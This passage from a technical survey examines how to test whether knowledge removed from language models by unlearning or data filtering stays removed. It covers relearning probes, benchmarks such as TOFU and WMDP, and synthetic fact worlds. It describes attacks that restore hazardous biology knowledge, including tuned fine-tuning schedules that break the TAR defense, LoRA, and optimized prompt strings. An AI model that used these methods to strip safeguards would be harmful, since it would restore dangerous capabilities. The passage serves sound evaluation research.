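# Testing in Synthetic Worlds Whether Knowledge Removed from an AI Model Stays Removed

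## What it means to restrict a model's knowledge, and how training can bring it back

Restricting the knowledge of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means producing a model that lacks a body of information it would otherwise have learned from its training data. One reason to do this is that privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted. Publishers also object when a model reproduces their books, and a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses could help someone build a biological weapon. A restriction needs to last because models often go through more training after it is applied. Since 2019, experiments have repeatedly found that knowledge that seemed to be gone came back after a little more training.

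### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the network. During training, a program feeds the model text and computes the loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process, called gradient descent, many times.

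Pretraining is the first and by far the longest run of this kind, usually on text collected from the web. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller dataset to teach the model a subject or a way of answering. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts information into the prompt, and the model uses it while answering.

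After a developer restricts a model's knowledge, fine-tuning may revive it, distillation may or may not carry it over to the student model, and a prompt can supply it outright. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post by one of researcher Aghyad Deeb's co-authors, concedes that even perfect removal from the weights cannot stop a model from relearning something in context or rediscovering it by reasoning.

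### Three ways to restrict a model

Developers can filter the training data before pretraining, removing documents that teach the unwanted subject. If the filter works, the knowledge never enters the weights. This is probably hard, according to the same post, because the filter must remove enough that a large model cannot guess what is missing, while leaving neighboring subjects intact. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also judged precise filtering impractical at the scale of pretraining data.

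A second approach is to train the model on everything but confine what it learns from chosen documents to a designated part of the weights, which the developer later deletes. One way to do this is gradient masking, which lets those documents update only the designated weights.

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material, here called the original model, and changes its weights until it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which holds examples it should still handle well. In privacy cases, the forget set is part of the training data. When the target is a capability, as Lee and colleagues point out, the forget set is only a curated sample that represents the capability, and the model may have learned the same thing from documents nobody collected.

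Whichever route the developer takes, the result is a restricted model. The natural comparison is a never-taught model, which has the same design but was trained without the target knowledge.

### The standard unlearning methods

Five methods recur in the experiments. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ be the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the forget set, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the same average over the retain set. These are the ordinary training losses. Each method below minimizes a new quantity by gradient descent.

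Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

$$-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

which makes the correct answers ever less probable. Nothing in this formula protects the rest of the model. Gradient difference therefore adds the retain loss:

$$-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, found that methods that used a retain set did better than those that used only the forget set, although none of the methods they tried unlearned well.

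Maximum entropy aims for ignorance rather than error. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities on forget examples are from uniform, that is, from giving every token the same chance.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) repairs a fault in gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed that gradient ascent soon wrecks the whole model, which ends up producing gibberish. The quantity it minimizes has no lower limit, and the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has lost the answer as before. They proposed minimizing

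$$\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $r$ stands for the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree. With $\beta=1$ it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, so the method stops pushing on examples it has already dealt with. As $\beta$ approaches zero the factor stays at 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

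Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output. With $h_\theta$ for the activations at a chosen layer, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term scrambles the activations on forget examples, and the second keeps the activations on retain examples close to their original values.

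All five formulas reward a change in what the model computes on the forget examples, but none includes a term for how easily later training could reverse that change.

### Suppression and removal

An example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the omission matters. It uses Phi-1.5, a small language model, fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When prompted with the first title and asked for more, the original model gave the second. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it gave "Tensor Law", a book that does not exist even in the invented world. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", and it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again in response to the same prompt.

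The title appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning text, and nobody could guess it from the other title, so the weights must have held it all along. This is suppression, in which the model no longer shows the knowledge but its weights still contain what is needed to bring it back with little training. Removal requires that the weights give no more help in regaining the knowledge than the weights of a model that was never taught it. A model that meets this standard can still learn the title if someone fine-tunes it on a text that contains it, but it would need that training as much as a model that had never been taught the title.

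Recent surveys make much the same distinction. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define behavioral suppression as blocking an output while the influence behind it may still be recoverable. They add that changing the weights does not by itself establish success. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a middle level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker but still partly there. It assigns most gradient-based methods to the lowest level, suppression, and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

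### Relearning as a probe

The idea of using renewed training to look for leftover knowledge predates current language models. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) describes a hypothetical program for reading handwritten digits after its owners have deleted the output for the number 9. The program could no longer answer "9", but it might still hold everything it had learned about the shape. One of the paper's probes was relearn time, the number of passes through the data that a network needs before its loss on the forgotten examples falls to a fixed threshold.

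They tried it on small image classifiers, some of which had to forget one celebrity's face out of ten. After gradient ascent, the network misclassified every image of that person, exactly as a network trained without those images did, but it relearned the face very quickly. Golatkar and colleagues proposed a method that adds noise to the weights that matter for the forgotten images. It gave relearn times closer to those of the network that had never seen the images, but lowered accuracy somewhat on the other faces. In the follow-up *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) described relearn time as a proxy for the information left in the weights, and wrote that merely hiding an output "is not proper forgetting".

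Researchers took up the question in language models a few years later. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Meta's Llama-2 model that they had fine-tuned to lose its knowledge of the novels. They scored it by Familiarity, a measure that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to check the model's continuations of a prompt for details specific to the books. It scored 77% lower than the original. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) then ran a much wider set of tests on the model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*.

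| Test | What Lynch and colleagues did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Still below the original, though the original also did badly |
| Jailbreak prompts | Used wording meant to coax the knowledge out | Modest rise in Familiarity |
| In-context relearning | Put opening lines or a plot summary in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
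| Fine-tuning | Trained on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000, close to the original's starting score |
| Trivia questions | Asked for short answers and two-way choices | Better than the original on short answers, slightly behind on choices |
| Latent knowledge | Trained simple classifiers to read answers off the activations | As accurate as on the original for easy questions |
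| Prompting baseline | Told the original model to feign ignorance | The unlearned model showed less Familiarity than the pretender |
| Side effects | Measured Familiarity with related subjects | Losses in English mythology and the making of the films |

The trivia result is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model to avoid Potter-specific words, and Familiarity counts such words, so the measure favored their method. Answering a question with two lettered choices doesn't require those words, and most of the gap disappeared on such questions.

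Some of the apparent recovery after fine-tuning could have been new learning. The 8,000 sentences were about a tenth of the whole series, and Hu and colleagues noticed that the first three books directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one asking who Harry's friends are. When Lynch and colleagues gave the original model the same training, it still did better than the unlearned one. In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of the fine-tuning text. In one, they dropped every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model still recovered the name, though recovery became harder the more unlearning they had applied.

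Later work has not overturned the basic finding. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered one of the model Yi-6B's scores from 78.90 to zero, and relearning raised it back to 78.21. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) again found that forgotten content returned after fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Why ordinary models leave the question open

If a restricted model pretrained on the web answers a forbidden question correctly after some fine-tuning, its weights may have kept the answer, or the fine-tuning text may have supplied it. The model may also have inferred the answer from knowledge it was allowed to keep. Golatkar and colleagues remarked in their 2019 paper that anyone can tell that a deleted photograph of a face probably showed two eyes, even if no trace of the photograph remains. The restriction failed only if the weights kept the answer. To tell these explanations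 apart, an experimenter needs to know what text the model was trained on and how a model never taught the restricted knowledge would have answered.

With ordinary models, it is hard to identify every document that taught a fact or to obtain a model that was never taught it. Pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens, and Maini and colleagues call establishing its contents an arduous task. A fact may have reached the model through records that nobody has identified, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out some of the documents that taught it. A never-taught model would require a second pretraining run on data cleaned of the target, which Zhang and colleagues describe as often intractable. A developer who could pay for the run would still have to find every document to delete.

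A synthetic world avoids both problems because the experimenter writes it. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned existing models on the result. Because the authors are fictional, a model could only have learned about them from this dataset, and the experimenter controls how often it sees them. The experimenter can also make the facts independent, so that learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's. The never-taught model becomes practical to train as well, because it is the same pretrained model fine-tuned without the invented authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards.

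When the target is a skill, the experimenter can train both models from scratch, as Lee and colleagues did with arithmetic. They trained a small original model on English text mixed with synthetic problems in all four operations. For the never-taught model, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text. They trained both models for 1,000 steps.

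## Choosing the comparison model, the score and the strength of the test

An experiment can refute the claim that a model's knowledge is gone only if the claim specifies the questions, the further training, the comparison model and a margin of error. For example, an experimenter might predict that after 500 steps of fine-tuning on half of the target facts, the restricted model will score at most three percentage points higher on questions about the other half than a never-taught model given the same fine-tuning. The prediction could cover five learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. The claim is false if the restricted model exceeds the margin at any of the five.

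These details matter because changing only the wording of the questions, the learning rate or the order of the training examples has reversed verdicts in published studies.

### Standards of forgetting, from weak to strong

| Standard, weakest first | What would refute the claim | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on direct questions | Correct answers to plainly worded questions | Facts that come out under another wording |
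| Low score on paraphrases and indirect questions | A correct answer to any wording | Facts that no tested prompt brings out |
| Outputs that match the never-taught model's | A measurable difference in output probabilities | Knowledge in the weights that doesn't currently affect the output |
| No held-out recovery | Fine-tuning on some removed facts brings back others | Knowledge that this particular fine-tuning doesn't revive |
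| Relearning no faster than the never-taught model | The restricted model reaches a given score with less training | Attacks nobody tried, and slow learning caused by general damage |

A low score on direct questions can be weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test called SUITE around real events, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They listed 25 facts about the disaster and wrote three questions for each. The direct question names the event and asks, for instance, how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The reverse question gives the figure of 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. The indirect question refers only to the disaster of January 1986, so the model has to identify the event before it can answer. Language models then wrote 15 variants of every question,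 and a fact counted as forgotten only if no variant got the tested model to reveal it.

The researchers first had the model unlearn the facts using only direct questions, as earlier benchmarks had done. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama-3.2-3B) | 92 | 92 | 100 |
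| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |

RMU appears almost completely successful on direct questions, but all 25 facts could still be recovered by asking in other ways. Adding reverse questions to the unlearning data and using a more varied retain set cut the share of facts recovered across all three kinds of question from 96% to 12% for NPO, but it stayed at 100% for RMU.

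Scoring the worst case over many wordings, where one right answer counts as knowing the fact, gives a model more chances to guess right. Suppose a model that knew nothing had a 1% chance of guessing right on each of a fact's 45 variants. If the guesses were independent, it would appear to know 36% of the facts. Guessing can especially inflate scores on reverse questions, because they all have the same answer. Peleg and colleagues could not measure the guessing because they had no model that was never taught the facts. In a synthetic world, the experimenter can ask one the same questions and subtract its score.

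SUITE also checks for the opposite fault, in which unlearning destroys neighboring knowledge. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After unlearning on the narrow data, most methods reduced this to zero. RMU reacted to every capitalized "Challenger", even in a question about Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean, but not to the lowercase word. A test limited to the forget set would have counted these results as thorough forgetting.

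Requiring a restricted model's outputs to match a never-taught model's catches two kinds of error. A restricted model that gets 5% on four-choice questions still knows the answers, because a model without them would get about 25%. A model that produces gibberish also fails to match, because a never-taught model gives a fluent wrong answer. But matching outputs are weak evidence about the weights. Lee and colleagues trained an original model until its outputs were almost identical to a never-taught model's, and it still relearned the removed skill much faster than the never-taught model did.

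The last two standards therefore involve further training. Testing for held-out recovery, the design Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used in 2024, gives direct evidence about particular facts. If facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data return, and a never-taught model doesn't produce them after the same training, they came from the weights. Relearning speed is a more demanding standard because it detects anything left over that makes the subject easier to learn again, including familiarity with the names or the style of the documents. It corresponds most closely to removal as defined earlier, and it is often the natural choice for a skill such as multiplication, which may have no separate facts to hold out.

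### Turning recovery into a number

Four scores recur in the experiments, and the invented figures below illustrate them. The figures describe a small model that learned 90% of a set of fictional facts, a copy of it after unlearning, a second copy that the experimenter both unlearned and distilled into a new network, and a model never taught the facts.

| Invented measurement | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, then distilled | Never-taught |
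|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy before fine-tuning | 90% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Held-out accuracy after the same fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 46% | 30% |
| Forget-set tokens needed to regain the original loss | 0 | 2 million | 12 million | 20 million |
| Step of the original's training at which it had the same loss | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The share of lost performance regained is

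$$R=\frac{A_{\text{restricted}}-A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the held-out questions after the same fine-tuning. Zero means that the restricted model did no better than the never-taught one, and 1 means full recovery. The unlearned model scores $(70-30)/(90-30)$, or 67%, and the distilled one 27%. Subtracting the never-taught model's accuracy matters because that model gained five points from fine-tuning with nothing to recover. If its accuracy comes close to the original's, the denominator shrinks and $R$ becomes unstable. In that case the facts are too easy to infer, and the experimenter needs a different set.

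Lee and colleagues used a normalized robustness score to judge how far an added step, in their case distillation into a partly randomized copy, improves on unlearning alone:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Here $P$ is performance on the forget task after relearning. A score of 0 means the added step did not improve resistance to relearning, and 1 means the model resists relearning as well as a never-taught one. The invented distilled model scores $(46-70)/(30-70)=0.60$. This score depends on how fragile the unlearned model was. If the unlearned model had recovered to 85% rather than 70%, the same distilled model would score 0.71 without being any harder to attack. Robustness scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that start from different unlearning methods.

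Accuracy after a fixed amount of fine-tuning leaves out how much training full recovery would take. Let $\ell_t(M)$ be a model's loss on unseen forget-set text after it has trained on $t$ tokens from the forget set. The number of tokens needed to regain the original loss is then

$$T(M)=\min\{\,t:\ \ell_t(M)\le \ell(M_{\text{original}})\,\}.$$

Dividing by the never-taught model's figure gives 0.1 for the invented unlearned model and 0.6 for the distilled one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on models meant to lack biology. It found that a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while one trained on strictly filtered text needed 92 million. Each fine-tuning step supplied 260,000 tokens of biology.

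However, a single threshold can hide much of the curve. Two models may reach the original loss at the same time even though one regained most of its knowledge early and the other only at the end. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing the safeguards of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), addresses this by measuring behavior throughout fine-tuning and combining the measurements into a "tamper resistance integral".

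Loss itself is hard to interpret, because an increase of 0.1 may be trivial for one subject and large for another. The compute ratio, from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, expresses it as a share of the original model's training. They record the original's loss on the subject throughout training, fit a smooth curve $L(s)$ that gives the loss at step $s$, and read the curve backwards:

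$$\mathrm{CR}(M)=\frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M)\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{original}})\big)}.$$

The invented unlearned model has the same loss as the original had at step 2,000 of 10,000, so its compute ratio is 0.2. The target is the never-taught model's ratio, 0.15, rather than zero. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments on synthetic children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on such stories, presumably because predicting a children's story mostly takes knowledge that has little to do with its topic. In an accompanying post, they add that the ratio is relative to an original model of the same size. A larger model can have a lower ratio on a removed subject than a smaller one and still be better at it.

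Shilov and colleagues similarly convert loss into tokens to measure how much a model learns from target documents that the developer failed to label. They train ordinary models on increasing amounts of target text and find the amount that gives the same loss as the restricted model. In one case, the restricted model had learned as much from 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%.

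High loss on the forget set can also mislead. After a developer deletes part of a network, the model may give unreasonably low probabilities to a whole class of words, which raises the loss even if the knowledge is intact. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a simple correction to the output probabilities before measuring the loss. They also plotted the loss token by token to check that the average did not depend on a few extreme values. Because a damaged model may learn everything slowly, they compared their restricted model with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when these matched its loss on permitted subjects.

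### How many questions the test needs

Suppose that a restricted model answers exactly 25% of 200 held-out four-choice questions correctly, just what guessing would give. The 95% interval around this result is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{200}}\approx\pm\,6\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The data are therefore compatible with a true accuracy of 31%. If the model retains a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $0.25+0.75k$, so an accuracy of 31% means $k=0.08$. About 8% of the facts, or 16 of the 200, could remain in a model that appears to be guessing.

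| Questions | 95% interval around 25% | Share of facts that could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.0 points | 8% |
| 800 | ±3.0 points | 4% |
| 3,200 | ±1.5 points | 2% |
| 12,800 | ±0.75 points | 1% |

Halving the undetected share takes four times as many questions. With real material this soon becomes impractical, but a program can write 12,800 facts about invented people as easily as 200. The facts need to be separate, because the answers to ten questions about one person's job will tend to be right or wrong together.

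Making the answers harder to guess helps even more. For example, the model might have to write out an answer it would almost never guess, such as an invented place name. If it gets none of 200 right, the 95% upper limit on the share of such questions it can answer is about 1.5%.

The calculation above takes the 25% guessing rate as known, which is reasonable if the experimenter has shuffled the answer options and made the facts independent. Otherwise, the experimenter has to estimate the rate from the never-taught model's accuracy, which has its own error. With 200 questions per model, the interval on the difference between the two models is about ±8.5 points, and the share that could go undetected rises to 11%. Adding questions also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which can be far larger than the error from sampling questions.

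### Tests that teach what they claim to detect

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argued that some tests put information into a model and then count it as recovered. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions it had not seen, although it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the dataset, but some of it may have come from practice with the multiple-choice format. An evaluator who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would probably have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

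They raised a similar worry about prompts. One attack searches automatically for a string of 100 tokens that, when placed before any question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. An earlier team had used it to get nearly 55% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying 55% of roughly 1,300 answers takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than those answers require.

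This calculation shows only that the answers would fit in the string, and the earlier team had tuned its string on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues supported the calculation with an experiment. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the test, used that model and seven of the questions to search for a string, and then gave the string to the ordinary version of the model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed on answers that the first model had memorized. But the ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the string may instead have helped it use what it already knew. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

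The format of the answer also made a large difference. With an optimized string in front of the questions, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the evaluator took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks showed the same pattern, especially on models unlearned with NPO. Letter scores returned to the original level, but scores based on the text of the answers did not. Relearning also took fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data.

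Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and downstream task awareness means it should cover the ways people will use the model. They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget" and report results for every combination of formats. They also suggest testing for memorized text, because finding some is strong evidence that the removal failed, although finding none proves little.

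Their criticism doesn't explain every recovery. They cite a result by Jakub Łucki's team in which training an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples can hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of questions. Feng and colleagues concede that their ways of measuring injected information are heuristic. A synthetic world allows a more direct measure, which is how much a never-taught model gains from the same fine-tuning or the same prompt.

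### How hard to attack

Fine-tuning has many settings, and a poorly tuned attack can make a weak defense look strong. If the learning rate is too low, little of the removed knowledge returns within the budget. If it is too high, the model breaks down and can't answer anything.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed how much such settings had affected earlier verdicts by retesting two defenses designed to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes the activations on harmful questions toward random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model to resist fine-tuning. Its developers called it the first method to hold up under the attacks they considered. Qi and colleagues tested the models the two teams had released,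 using only the kinds of attack the teams had said their defenses covered.

| What Qi and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffled RepNoise's fine-tuning data, in five runs | At two learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as an undefended model |
| Repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each | The best run of each passed 60% on WMDP biology; the original paper had reported two failures and one recovery to about 45% |
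| Replaced the teams' training code with a widely used library | Attacks on both defenses succeeded more consistently |
| Raised TAR's learning rate more gradually at the start, then lowered it over time | The attack recovered most of the knowledge reliably |
| Put WMDP questions to an early TAR model in its chat format and read the full replies | Accuracy above 45%, not 25%, with no fine-tuning at all |

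The gradual start worked because TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Gradients became so large that they appeared to wreck the model before it could relearn anything, and smaller first steps avoided this. Relearning more slowly than a never-taught model therefore suggests that something is interfering with the training, which an attacker may be able to get around, rather than that the removal was especially thorough. TAR also damaged the model's general abilities, and a later version scored 4.8% on grade-school mathematics problems, down from 74.4%.

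The TAR team hid a further weakness by reporting a mean over 28 attacks. Only two of these used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The team's own results showed that LoRA broke the defense, but the two LoRA attacks barely changed the mean. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case prominently, since an attacker will use whichever method works.

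An appendix to *Representation Noising* had already reported that its defense, RepNoise, was sensitive to random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The defense held for three passes through the data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another, at the same learning rate. The problem persists in newer comparisons. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, on a harmfulness score where lower is better. After 20 passes through the data, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, and BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. The paper's main results came from the first seed, the only one with which RepNoise scored better.

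Since then, systematic searches have begun to replace hand-picked attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each combination of attack and model to find the most damaging settings. They counted only settings that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search favored attacks that made one model comply with harmful requests but cut its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to an attacker. Under its worst-case attack, every model scored above 0.74 for compliance with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

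Hossain and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack. When the attack was limited to at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defense called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defenses in that comparison ended at 0.82 or higher. The same defense could look excellent or useless depending on the attack. Their search procedure also applies to tests of knowledge removal, but their numbers do not, because they studied models trained to refuse rather than models that lack the knowledge.

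A worst-case score is the highest of many noisy results, so on average it is too high. If a model that only guesses takes the 200-question test after each of 40 independent fine-tuning runs, its best score will typically be about 32%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. To avoid this bias, an experimenter can choose the most damaging settings on one set of held-out questions and report the score on another. The never-taught model needs its own search over the same settings, so that both models face an equally strong attack. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they attacked every model at several learning rates and reported the highest forget-task score for each.

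The remaining choice is the fine-tuning budget. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. They describe this as a limited attacker and expect larger budgets to bring partial recovery even in models trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens, about 180 times as many. At that scale, models that were never taught the subject learn it too, so the useful result is the gap at each budget between their learning curve and that of the model whose knowledge was removed.

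Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 label means only that the safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent for a restricted model states which kinds of fine-tuning the evaluator tried, on what data and for how many steps. A large number of steps can be less reassuring than it sounds, because running them can be inexpensive. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in Deep Ignorance, a study of filtered training data, cost about $200. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to break a safeguard changes with the size of the model.

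## Building the synthetic world and teaching it to the model

The simplest synthetic world is a list of people who don't exist, each with a birthday, an employer and a few other attributes that a program picked at random. The program then writes sentences about them, and the model trains on those sentences. The experimenter decides whether any fact follows from another, how often each fact appears and in how many wordings, and whether the model learns them in pretraining or fine-tuning. These decisions affect how easily a model unlearns a fact, so an unlearning method that looks effective in one world can look useless in another.

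### How the fact worlds are made

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Their program gives each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. It draws the first five independently, with 67,200 possible birth dates and between 100 and 1,000 options for each of the others. The city of work is the city of the employer's headquarters, so a model can infer it from the employer. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program picks the wording of each from about 50 templates. If it also shuffles the sentences, one person can have about 11 trillion different biographies. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), enlarged the population to 20 million.

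*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used an adapted version of the biographies in which no fact follows from any other, so a correct answer must come from memory rather than reasoning. It also cites evidence that small models trained on these biographies store facts much as large language models do.

Even when answers are chosen at random, some are easier to guess than others. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests scored only the first token of the answer. Always guessing the most common first token was correct for 1.5% of employers but 37% of universities, presumably because so many university names begin with "University".

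The number of wordings made a far larger difference. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a small model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, with the sentences in a fixed order, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly.

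They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to find out why. When the model had trained on varied biographies, a classifier could identify all six attributes as soon as the model had read the person's name. When it had trained on single biographies, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the words just before the employer. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person.

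A model trained on only one biography per person would therefore pass a question-based test of forgetting without any unlearning, even though it can recite the biographies. Before removing any knowledge, the experimenter has to confirm that the original model answers new questions about the target facts.

Maini and colleagues' TOFU dataset has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for 50 authors without specifying any details. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and their book titles repeatedly used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model trained on similar text could have guessed many of these details. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace,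 birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied random words from real book titles.

They then fine-tuned models on the answers for five passes through the data. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The never-taught model trains on all the others, so it learns the style of the questions and lacks only the facts about the authors in the forget set. A model that has seen no invented authors would be a worse comparison, because it would also need to learn the style during a relearning test.

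TOFU's answers are full sentences, which makes them harder to score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after it on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in order. The model could not have known anything about TOFU's fictional authors before fine-tuning, so the 0.36 presumably came from common words and words repeated from the question.

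Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, built their dataset, PISTOL, to avoid this problem and two others. They objected that GPT-4 had written TOFU, and that its fictional authors were unconnected, unlike people and companies in real records. PISTOL consists of fictional sales and employment contracts that a program fills in with random letters and numbers, producing company names like Empblq LLC and employee names like Jkeq Cyfz. Each contract has 20 attributes, each with one short question and answer. The main dataset has 20 contracts linking 24 companies and people, which gives 400 question-answer pairs.

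The experimenter can draw any network of contracts. In the main dataset, company A has signed eight contracts and company B seven, including one with each other. Qiu and colleagues compared unlearning this contract with unlearning one between A and a less connected company, C. They scored the result as

$$100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2},$$

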